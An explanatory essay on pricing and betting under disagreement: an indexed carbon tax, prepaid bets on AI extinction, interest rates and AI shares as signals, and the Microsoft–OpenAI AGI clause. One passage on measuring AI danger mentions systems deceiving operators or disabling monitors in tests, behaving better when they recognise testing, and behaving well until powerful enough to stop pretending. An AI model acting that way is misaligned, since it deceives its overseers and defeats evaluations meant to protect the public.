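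*A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities* (McKitrick, 2011, *Energy Economics*) gave the idea a theoretical basis. Economists usually want a carbon tax to equal the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, but that harm arrives after long and uncertain delays. Some models calculate an ideal path for the tax by assuming away most of the uncertainty. Others update the tax using the observed effects of policy, but may take discouragingly long to find the right rate. McKitrick instead bases the tax on a measurable quantity that emissions affect. Under certain assumptions, a simple transformation of that measurement approximates the ideal tax well, and in numerical examples it tracks both straight and curved paths.

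Temperature shows how much warming has happened, but not how much damage a degree does, so somebody still has to choose the number that converts degrees into dollars, the 20 in the formula. The economist Robert Murphy made this the centre of a critique on the energy blog MasterResource. He argued that sceptics will sign only if the tax starts low, and people who fear catastrophe will sign only if it then jumps at the first sign of warming. But temperatures vary naturally from year to year, so a steep rule would sometimes impose a heavy tax because of a brief spike. McKitrick replied that every climate policy involves a guess about damage, and that this one at least corrects its direction as evidence arrives.

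*When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (Murphy 2010) responded by reversing McKitrick's proposal, with a tax that would start at $100 a tonne and fall by 1% for every 1% by which warming lagged behind the IPCC's models. An RSS scientist quoted by the fact-checking site Science Feedback put the models' average tropical warming trend for 1979–2017 at 1.73 times the RSS trend and 2.38 times the UAH trend. On those figures, Murphy's tax would have fallen to about $58 or $42. McKitrick's tax would have reached only $29 by 2017 even if the tropics had warmed as fast as the IPCC thought possible.

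The starting rate can matter more than the temperatures measured later. A low rate leaves the worried party exposed to the danger while evidence accumulates, and a high rate makes the sceptic pay during the same period. McKitrick thinks the best carbon tax is zero and described the indexed tax to Murphy as "a near approximation to doing nothing". His offer can still be honest, since a contract of this kind depends on each side expecting to do well, but a worried party has reason to consider which side chose the starting rate.

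### Bringing expected warming into present decisions

A tax of $4.70 would barely reduce emissions, but McKitrick argues that investors care about the tax over the life of what they build. Suppose a firm in 2007 is considering a plant that will run from 2017 to 2047 and emit a million tonnes of carbon a year. Before discounting, it would expect to pay about $1.9 billion in tax if it expects the fastest IPCC warming, or about $260 million if it expects the recent trend to continue. A firm that gives each path an even chance would budget for $1.1 billion, and might build something cleaner as a result. It would also have a strong reason to pay for accurate forecasts.

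*An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions* (McKitrick) adds a futures market extending perhaps 30 years ahead. The government would auction certificates, each exempting its holder from the tax on one tonne emitted in a named future year. If certificates for 2037 sold for $30, that would mean, ignoring interest, that traders expected T to reach 1.5°C by then. A scientist who foresaw sudden warming could buy certificates while they were cheap. *Information aggregation in a prediction market for climate outcomes* (Aliakbari and McKitrick, 2018) describes a trading mechanism whose prices converge on unbiased forecasts if traders are risk-neutral. Risk aversion slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

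Others also saw the market as essential. Frank Jotzo, commenting at Climate CoLab (2014), liked the indexed tax but wanted tradable credits so that present prices would reflect expected temperatures. A post at Econlib went further and suggested using the futures price to set today's tax. That would shorten the delay, but it would also let a large emitter lower its own tax by selling futures.

Markets react to expected climate policy. Lemoine (2013) found that American coal prices rose by $1.30 per short ton when a climate bill unexpectedly collapsed in the Senate in 2010. Lemoine also points out that an expected tax can make fossil fuels cheaper today, so emissions may rise before the tax starts, even if the policy reduces total emissions over time.

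### Delay, disputed data and later governments

Temperature responds slowly to emissions, and a three-year average adds about another eighteen months of delay if warming is steady. McKitrick replies that the tropical troposphere should warm earlier than the surface, and that investors look ahead. Murphy raises a harder case, in which natural cooling hides the warming for five years while the chance to prevent severe damage passes. McKitrick answers that if people know the IPCC is right, they will anticipate the higher tax, and if they do not know, nobody is in a position to choose correctly. But people can choose sensibly without knowing the outcome, as a homeowner does when insuring against a 1% chance of fire. If some damage is irreversible, a worried party can reasonably want protection before the evidence arrives, and a tax that rises only after measured warming does not provide it.

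The tax also depends on which temperature series is used. In 2007 the UAH series alone would have given a tax of $3.60 and the RSS series alone $5.80. The ratios from Science Feedback imply that the RSS trend was about 38% steeper than the UAH trend, so the gap would have widened. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, objected that no temperature series was good enough to base the policy on. McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the data before imposing any policy, which would leave sceptics with the outcome they prefer, no policy, in the meantime.

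Even a single temperature series is revised over time. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) measures anomalies from the 1991–2020 average, a reference period centred 17 years later than the one in McKitrick's formula. It also reports a global warming trend of 0.16°C per decade. If the tropics had warmed at that rate, switching to the new reference period would lower T by about 0.27°C and the tax by $5.40, more than the opening rate, with no change in actual temperatures. The contract would have to fix the reference period and specify what happens when scientists revise their methods.

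Averaging smooths out the noise well. Spencer reported a tropical anomaly of 0.03°C for February 2026 and 0.58°C for May. A tax set by the monthly UAH reading would have risen by $11 in those three months, while one set by a three-year average would hardly have changed.

Murphy also doubted that Congress would cut a tax it had come to rely on, whatever the temperature did. McKitrick called this irrelevant because other climate policies have the same defect. But the defect matters more here, because sceptics accept the rule only if they believe the tax can fall. Believers have the opposite worry, that a later government will abolish the tax just as it starts to have an effect. An investor who gives the rule a 50% chance of surviving will plan for half the expected tax. Certificates might help, because their holders would lose money if a government repealed the tax, and so would lobby to keep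 it.

No government appears to have adopted the scheme. McKitrick presented it at the House of Lords in July 2013, where, according to The Register (2013), the idea of an evidence-based tax alarmed some of the audience. In a foreword to the paper, the economist David Henderson conceded that no government showed any sign of relying mainly on a uniform carbon tax, which McKitrick considers a precondition. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes the most similar mechanism in policy debates. That mechanism deals with uncertainty about how much a given tax will reduce emissions, and does not require anyone to settle, or bet on, how much the planet will warm.

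### Looking for a thermometer for AI danger

To copy this tax, a policy on AI would need a public measure that rises gradually and starts moving well before the harm is done. The two sides would also have to expect different readings from it in the meantime. Under a capability trigger, which imposes a duty all at once, each side could have a lot to gain from fighting over one result, as Johnson & Johnson and Auris did over a $400 million milestone. With a graded measure, neither side has much to gain from such a fight if a small change in the reading changes the charge only slightly.

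Counts of AI incidents are public and graded, but they rise as more people use AI and as reporting improves. A popular, fairly safe chatbot could generate thousands of incidents while a far more dangerous system inside one laboratory generated none. Dividing by usage would help only with the growth in use. Developers charged for each incident would also have a reason to conceal them.

Safety test results are a closer analogue to measured temperature. An evaluator could publish the share of simulated tasks in which a system deceives its operators or disables a monitor, and a government could tie a charge on further training to that percentage. The measure could move years before a catastrophe, and people who disagree about AI risk might well disagree about where it is heading. However, a developer can train its system to do well on a known test, whereas no single oil company can cool the tropics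 or alter the satellite record. A system might also behave better because it recognises that someone is testing it.

Measures of capability, such as the length of task a system can complete unaided, also change early. But sceptics who doubt only the danger would expect a charge based on capability to rise as fast as the worried party expects. If everyone expected the charge to rise, developers could also hurry to train systems beforehand, much as Lemoine's coal users burn more before a tax begins.

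The analogy fails if catastrophe comes without warning. In the two-state example, a halt was worth 150 to the worried state. If warning signs would appear in time in only two of five cases, a halt that depends on them is worth 60, and the contract becomes a pure bet. The problem is worse if the worried party fears a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Both sides then expect good test results, so the charge stays low whichever side is right. A futures market could not solve this, because a certificate for a year that nobody lives to see is worthless, and traders would price it based on the scenarios in which they survive.

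## Personal bets on whether AI will end the world

Someone who makes an ordinary bet on human extinction can never collect, because they would be dead if they won. A prepaid bet avoids this problem by having the optimist pay the pessimist now. The pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. If the world ends before then, the pessimist will have had the use of the money.

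### The terms of three prepaid bets

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. He paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that does not share human aims has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if an AI-driven war has killed most people. He offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect if the world ended.

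Yudkowsky explained in a comment that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted Caplan to bet on humanity's survival because of that winning streak, and warned that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view about the odds.

Gregory Colbourn and Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo, a donor who had lost faith in AI safety work and turned to animal welfare, put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Under the terms described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive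 at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo planned to direct the money to The Humane League, an animal charity.

Colbourn then accepted Caplan's terms too. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030.

In all three bets, the pessimist owes twice what the optimist paid, but the time allowed for repayment varies. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to a real (after-inflation) interest rate of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year.

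| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Time | Implied real interest rate | Owed on a loan at 5% real interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | $189 |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% | €11,960 |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 years | at least 19% | about $300 |

### Why a pessimist should prefer a cheap loan

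In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Caplan had already said the bet was mainly that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Suppose a pessimist could borrow $100 from a bank for 13 years at 3% real interest. If the world ends, the pessimist repays neither the bank nor Caplan. If it survives, the pessimist owes the bank $147 or Caplan $200, so the bank loan is $53 cheaper. A pessimist who gives doom a probability d therefore expects to save (1 − d) × $53 by choosing the bank, which is about $48 at 10% and about 50 cents at 99%. The bank loan is the better choice unless the pessimist is certain of doom.

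A pessimist can bet on extinction without finding a willing opponent by borrowing at ordinary interest rates from a bank that ignores the risk. The bank effectively takes the sceptic's side, because it charges nothing extra for the chance that nobody will be alive to repay.

Beliefs still determine whether someone should borrow at all. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would cancel his debt to Grilo, so his expected repayment was €10,000, the amount he had received. Grilo expected to earn 5% a year after inflation from shares, so he needed about a 60% chance of full repayment for the bet to be worthwhile. If both men valued money the same way, the deal would be purely a bet. But Colbourn believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more than twice as much good as the same sum in 2028, so by his reckoning he gained even if he was certain to repay. The two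 could therefore have traded without disagreeing about extinction.

The loan argument still applies to Colbourn. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, suggested that Colbourn borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years, or about 11% interest a year. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose the collateral. Even at 15% throughout, he would have owed about €16,700 in January 2028, well below the €20,000 plus inflation that he promised Grilo.

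Caplan thinks that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years. That would make sense for someone with Colbourn's forecast, but not for most worried people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's final median forecast was a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.3% a year, which would justify paying about 0.3 percentage points more interest than someone who expected no catastrophe. Even if the whole 20% fell within the next ten years, it would justify only a little over 2 points more. By their own forecast, these borrowers would still have an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

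### Who bears the risk that nobody pays

A careful optimist would want proof that the pessimist can repay, but providing it can remove the pessimist's reason to bet. Suppose Colbourn had €20,000 and locked it away until 2028 as a guarantee. PauseAI would receive €10,000 from Grilo, and if the world survived, Colbourn would give Grilo the full €20,000. If Colbourn instead donated €10,000 to PauseAI himself, PauseAI would receive the same amount and he would have €10,000 left. He could also donate all €20,000. Commenters on Grilo's post, citing similar remarks by Yudkowsky, argued that a pessimist has nothing to gain from a fully secured bet.

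Colbourn replied that his money would stay invested in start-ups and cryptocurrency, which he expected to more than double in value if the world survived. Suppose €20,000 of these assets grows by a factor of k. After paying Grilo, he would have €(20,000k − 20,000). If he had instead sold half to fund the donation himself, he would have €10,000k. The secured bet would therefore leave him with more money only if his investments more than doubled (k > 2). One commenter said that in that case he was really betting on high returns to capital, not on doom.

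Without security, the optimist bears the risk of default. The belief that attracts someone to the bet can also make them a bad debtor, since someone who expects the world to end in four years has little reason to save for repayment. One commenter argued that such a person should rationally spend everything and deal with the damage to their reputation in the unlikely event that they survived. Colbourn objected that burning the commons for short-term gain had created the danger. Grilo trusted Colbourn partly because of his altruistic motives, and could tolerate a default risk of up to 40%.

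Colbourn also looked for ways to secure larger bets. He owned a rental house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract using it as collateral would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent would have to be someone both sides trusted. An automated contract holding cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices crashed.

A 2026 proposal would set the payment date a year after the bet is decided, so the pessimist could spend everything beforehand and still have time to earn the money back after losing. This solves the pessimist's problem, but the optimist would have to rely on the pessimist's future earnings, which might be poor if AI had taken over much of the work. An extra year would also cut the implied interest rate on Grilo's bet from 21% to 16%, and if the world ended during that year, Grilo would have won the bet but collected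 nothing.

The pessimist may also not have long to enjoy the money, and a sudden catastrophe could leave much of it unspent. Giving it away immediately avoids this problem only if the recipient can use it in time. Colbourn planned to immediately give the money to PauseAI, which he hoped would help prevent or delay the catastrophe.

### Bets as signals and donations

The stakes have mostly been too small to matter to either side. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post mocked the idea of using trivial sums to show sincerity about the most important issues of the day. Colbourn, however, offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people volunteered to bet against him, one for up to six figures. There were too few pessimists to bet with and too few ways to guarantee repayment.

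Colbourn defended the bet mainly as a way to show how seriously he took the danger. He thought it worthwhile if the attention persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously. He would have preferred to bet against an effective accelerationist ("e/acc"), someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Grilo's payment was also effectively a donation to PauseAI, in exchange for a later donation to animal welfare.

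Some commenters reasonably objected that bets become a worse guide to people's beliefs when some bettors accept bad odds for publicity. If Colbourn could have borrowed at a steady 10%, he would have owed about €14,200, at least €5,800 less than he agreed to pay in the public bet. That difference reflects the value he placed on attention rather than how likely he thought extinction was. Grilo's side is little more informative, because anyone with the same alternative investments who thought Colbourn reliable could have taken it while giving extinction by 2028 a 35% chance.

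### Bets that both sides can live to settle

The loan argument applies only if the pessimist owes money whenever the world survives. An ordinary loan would not replicate a bet with further conditions. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post, for example, had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that does not share human aims and the world survives anyway. Ignoring interest, the commenter's expected gain is positive if the chance of that outcome is above 1%.

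Caplan has also made a bet about economic upheaval with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, while growth of 3% a year would multiply it by only about 1.8.

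Neither side pays in advance, so the bet contains no loan. With Caplan staking $5,000 against Karnofsky's $1,000, Karnofsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of upheaval is above one in six, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it is below that. This assumes a dollar is equally useful in every outcome. Suppose instead that Karnofsky's wealth follows world output and that, as in the earlier insurance example, his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth. If the boom were the only upheaval he expected, he would need to give it about a 31% chance to want the bet, because another $5,000 matters less to someone four times richer. If he expected only the collapse, about 5% would be enough.

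Karnofsky let Caplan judge the result, and Caplan promised to count unusual production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in outer space. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is clear, the stakes are void, though a backup judge will still name a winner. The bet therefore excludes extinction and concerns the broader claim that AI will soon make the economy behave in unprecedented ways.

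Another 2026 suggestion is that pessimists bet on the adoption of protective policies, such as a US moratorium on new data centres before 2030. A pessimist expects to live longer if the moratorium passes, so money is worth more to them if they win the bet than if they lose it. They could therefore accept worse odds than their forecast alone would justify. But the bet creates a moral hazard, because anyone on the other side gains by blocking the policy. It is also unclear when money would be most useful to someone who wants to reduce the danger, since it might do more good if a weak policy narrowly passed than if a strong one had already solved the problem.

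### Interest rates as a bet on survival

Like Caplan in a prepaid bet, the buyer of a government bond pays now and receives more later, provided people are still alive to pay and collect. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who feared imminent extinction would have little reason to lend, so interest rates would rise.

The argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

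r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance of death. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. A higher risk of extinction raises ρ. Harmless AI that greatly speeds up growth raises g, and people who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save. For example, if ρ is 1% and σ is 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

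There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and led people to save more and spend more on education. They also cite studies finding that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less.

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was only 1.6%. The paper concluded that either investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon, or markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could borrow cheaply or bet that interest rates would rise. Betting on higher rates has an advantage over a prepaid bet, because it can pay out before a catastrophe, as soon as other investors become worried. If the real rate on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, the bond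 would lose about 44% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. If investors never became worried, or became worried only in the week before the catastrophe, the pessimist would gain nothing useful.

Halperin returned to the subject in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March. The 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin thought it was still far lower than it would be if markets expected an AI-driven transformation soon.

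Interest rates are better at ruling out extreme forecasts than moderate ones. If most investors shared Colbourn's estimate of a 50% chance of doom in under four years, short-term real rates would rise above 20%. But a 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years would add only about 0.75 percentage points. Changes of that size are hard to interpret. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that many estimates of the natural real interest rate (the rate once temporary shocks have passed) had risen by about one point since 2020, but could not explain the rise by news about AI, government budgets or central bank policy.

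### Why the same news could push rates down

Economists have challenged the growth half of the argument more than the extinction half. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) points out that AI might create much better things to buy. If a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future, people might save more, and interest rates would fall. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) accept that new goods could stop faster growth from raising rates, but note that rates should still rise if people expect AI to kill everyone.

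If investors fear a disaster that would destroy most of their wealth but leave them alive, they may save more as a precaution and push interest rates down. Someone who worries that AI will impoverish or disempower humanity without killing it could therefore lose money by betting on higher rates, even if other investors came to share the worry.

Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed. Blockworks reports that the economist Caleb Maresca reached opposite conclusions in two papers. In one, people rush to invest before AI replaces human labour, and interest rates rise. In the other, the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A person who expects to lose their job while the owners of AI grow rich has a strong reason to save.

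The most direct test so far goes against the simple prediction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that bond buyers earn, fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moving towards an earlier arrival of AGI. Christensen and Rudebusch likewise found that their estimates of the natural rate of interest fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases.

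In a simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 percentage points a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who save a large share of their wealth, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

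Company spending suggests more optimism about growth than interest rates do. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. Spending this much risks bankruptcy unless the firms can expect profits to grow to match. This weakens the case that low interest rates show investors expect little from AI, but it isn't evidence about the risk of extinction, since a firm has no reason to plan for profits after everyone is dead.

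### AI shares as protection against AI

Someone who fears losing their income to AI could buy shares in AI companies, which might rise sharply if that happened. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this strategy. AI agents generated most of the paper, and Chen says in the human-written preface that one proposition, on whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The paper's result on extinction is separate from that proposition and follows from simple reasoning.

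The model's "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, leaving the household with 75% of its previous consumption (0.5 × 1.5). AI companies' share of dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' grow to 1.2 times. The household is risk-averse enough in the model that an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it after the loss, so it will pay a high price for AI shares. These shares offer only partial protection, because founders and early investors hold much of the best AI equity and the public cannot buy it.

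If the singularity kills everyone, the shares pay nothing to anybody. The greater the share of singularities that end in extinction, the less the protection is worth. The model gives these price-dividend ratios (a share's price divided by its annual dividend) when the chance of a singularity is 1% a year:

| Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
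|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

High AI share prices are poor evidence about extinction risk. Investors might push them up because they expect large profits or want insurance against losing their jobs, while a growing fear of extinction would push prices down. Buying the shares helps a pessimist only in disasters that the pessimist survives and that leave markets working. A catastrophe bond, which pays out after a specified disaster, has the same limitation. Betting against AI shares could pay off earlier, if other investors came to fear extinction and sold. But the pessimist would lose money while AI companies kept growing, even if their success was bringing the catastrophe closer.

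## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause and promises tied to extreme profits

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Billions of dollars were at stake, compared with a few hundred in most of the personal bets. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, before it was triggered.

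### How the clause changed

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that had just set up a profit-making arm. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, as saying that licensing was meant to fund the building of AGI.

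A great deal of money came to depend on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs something more concrete. According to Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a conflict of interest, because a declaration would have let it keep its later models from Microsoft.

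The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. Ticong instead describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration by the board, which would let OpenAI cut Microsoft off earlier if the board declared AGI.

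Profit is easier to measure than whether AI outperforms people at most jobs, but it is not a measure of the same thing. If several developers sold equally good systems, competition could hold OpenAI's profits far below $100 billion even after AI had overtaken people at most jobs. The reported test also depended on a forecast of what the systems could earn, and the two companies had opposite interests in how high that forecast was.

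| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board, perhaps subject to the profit test | Access to later models |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and access to confidential research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, as far as the published terms show |

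Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The announcement did not say who would choose the panel.

On 27 February 2026 the companies jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded from that wording that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the panel had also been dropped. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement did not mention the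 research methods.

No further change seems to have followed. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the same terms in late July.

### Whether the companies disagreed in 2019

The companies' own statements only partly support the idea that the clause was a deal based on different beliefs, with OpenAI thinking AGI was near and Microsoft thinking it was far off.

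The best evidence comes from Microsoft emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the technology news site GeekWire, which examined more than 200 of the court documents, Microsoft was reluctant to expand its support for OpenAI in early 2018. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. But Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* quotes another message relaying one man's feeling that OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Another executive, Jason Zander, feared that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and produce a major innovation there.

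By the summer of 2019 Microsoft had other reasons to invest, none of which depended on how soon AGI would arrive. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he and Scott had found OpenAI's work on language models more promising than the alternatives. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected most of the money to come from selling OpenAI computing power through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In public, Microsoft (2019) said the partnership would help "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence".

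The New York Times article *With $1 Billion From Microsoft* (2019) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues believed they could rebuild human intelligence with enough data and computing power. OpenAI's announcement said that a hard technical path lay ahead. OpenAI's leaders were probably more confident than Microsoft's, but neither company published a probability or a date for AGI.

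The clause could also have made sense even if Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed about AGI. The deal gave Microsoft a large cloud customer and a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, to which it would otherwise have had no rights. A tenant might accept a lease that ends if the landlord sells the building, even if the tenant expects a sale, as long as the rent is low enough. Similarly, Microsoft's doubts about AGI would have affected how large a discount it wanted for leaving AGI out of the licence. OpenAI wanted the exclusion so that AGI would stay under the control of a non-profit.

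### Why the clause became more expensive for Microsoft

Losing access to OpenAI's models would have hurt Microsoft more as its dependence on them grew. Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built its AI products around those models. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report from the Musk trial. Until October 2025 the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself, which left it without an obvious substitute.

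Suppose, with invented figures, that Microsoft in 2019 saw a 5% chance of losing access to later models worth $20 billion to it, an expected loss of $1 billion. If by 2025 it saw a 25% chance of losing models worth $200 billion, the expected loss would be $50 billion. Even if its view of AGI had not changed and the chance had stayed at 5%, its growing dependence on the models would have raised the expected loss to $10 billion.

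Later reports give a rough idea of how much money was at stake for Microsoft. It received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), and around 70% of its AI business depended on OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). These figures overstate what a declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft, because OpenAI would still have needed to buy computing power afterwards. Microsoft has since begun to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, and the rewritten deal left it free to compete with OpenAI directly (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

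### How the two sides bargained the clause away

In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board reaching AGI, paying investors their capped returns and ending the relationship, with no legal recourse for investors who objected. In practice, Microsoft had bargaining power long before that point. Its first $1 billion made up 85% of the money investors had contributed, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

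In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company. A funding round led by the investment firm SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft agreed and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return, it received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and the right to use models built after AGI. The companies negotiated these terms together, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI got in exchange for weakening the clause.

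The rest of the clause lasted six more months. In April 2026 OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. A declaration of AGI could no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but those payments were capped at a total of $38 billion, according to The Information. This was at least the third revision of the companies' agreement since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

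The example of the two states shows when a contract of this kind will survive bargaining. If the halt would cost the sceptic 100 but is worth only 60 to the worried state, the worried state would give up the promise for anything above 12. A sceptic that thinks the trigger has a 1% chance will pay at most 1 to escape, so the contract stands. If the sceptic's estimate rises above 12%, it will pay more than 12, and both sides prefer to cancel.

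A pure bet therefore tends to be cancelled once the parties stop disagreeing, and warning signs could easily convince the sceptic before the trigger is met. If the halt were worth 150 to the worried state, the promise would survive even after the disagreement ended. The worried state is compensated when it cancels a pure bet, but other countries that were relying on the halt receive nothing.

### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

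When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in March 2019, it also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI 2019). Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap partly as a safety measure, because a company that can earn without limit has more reason to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

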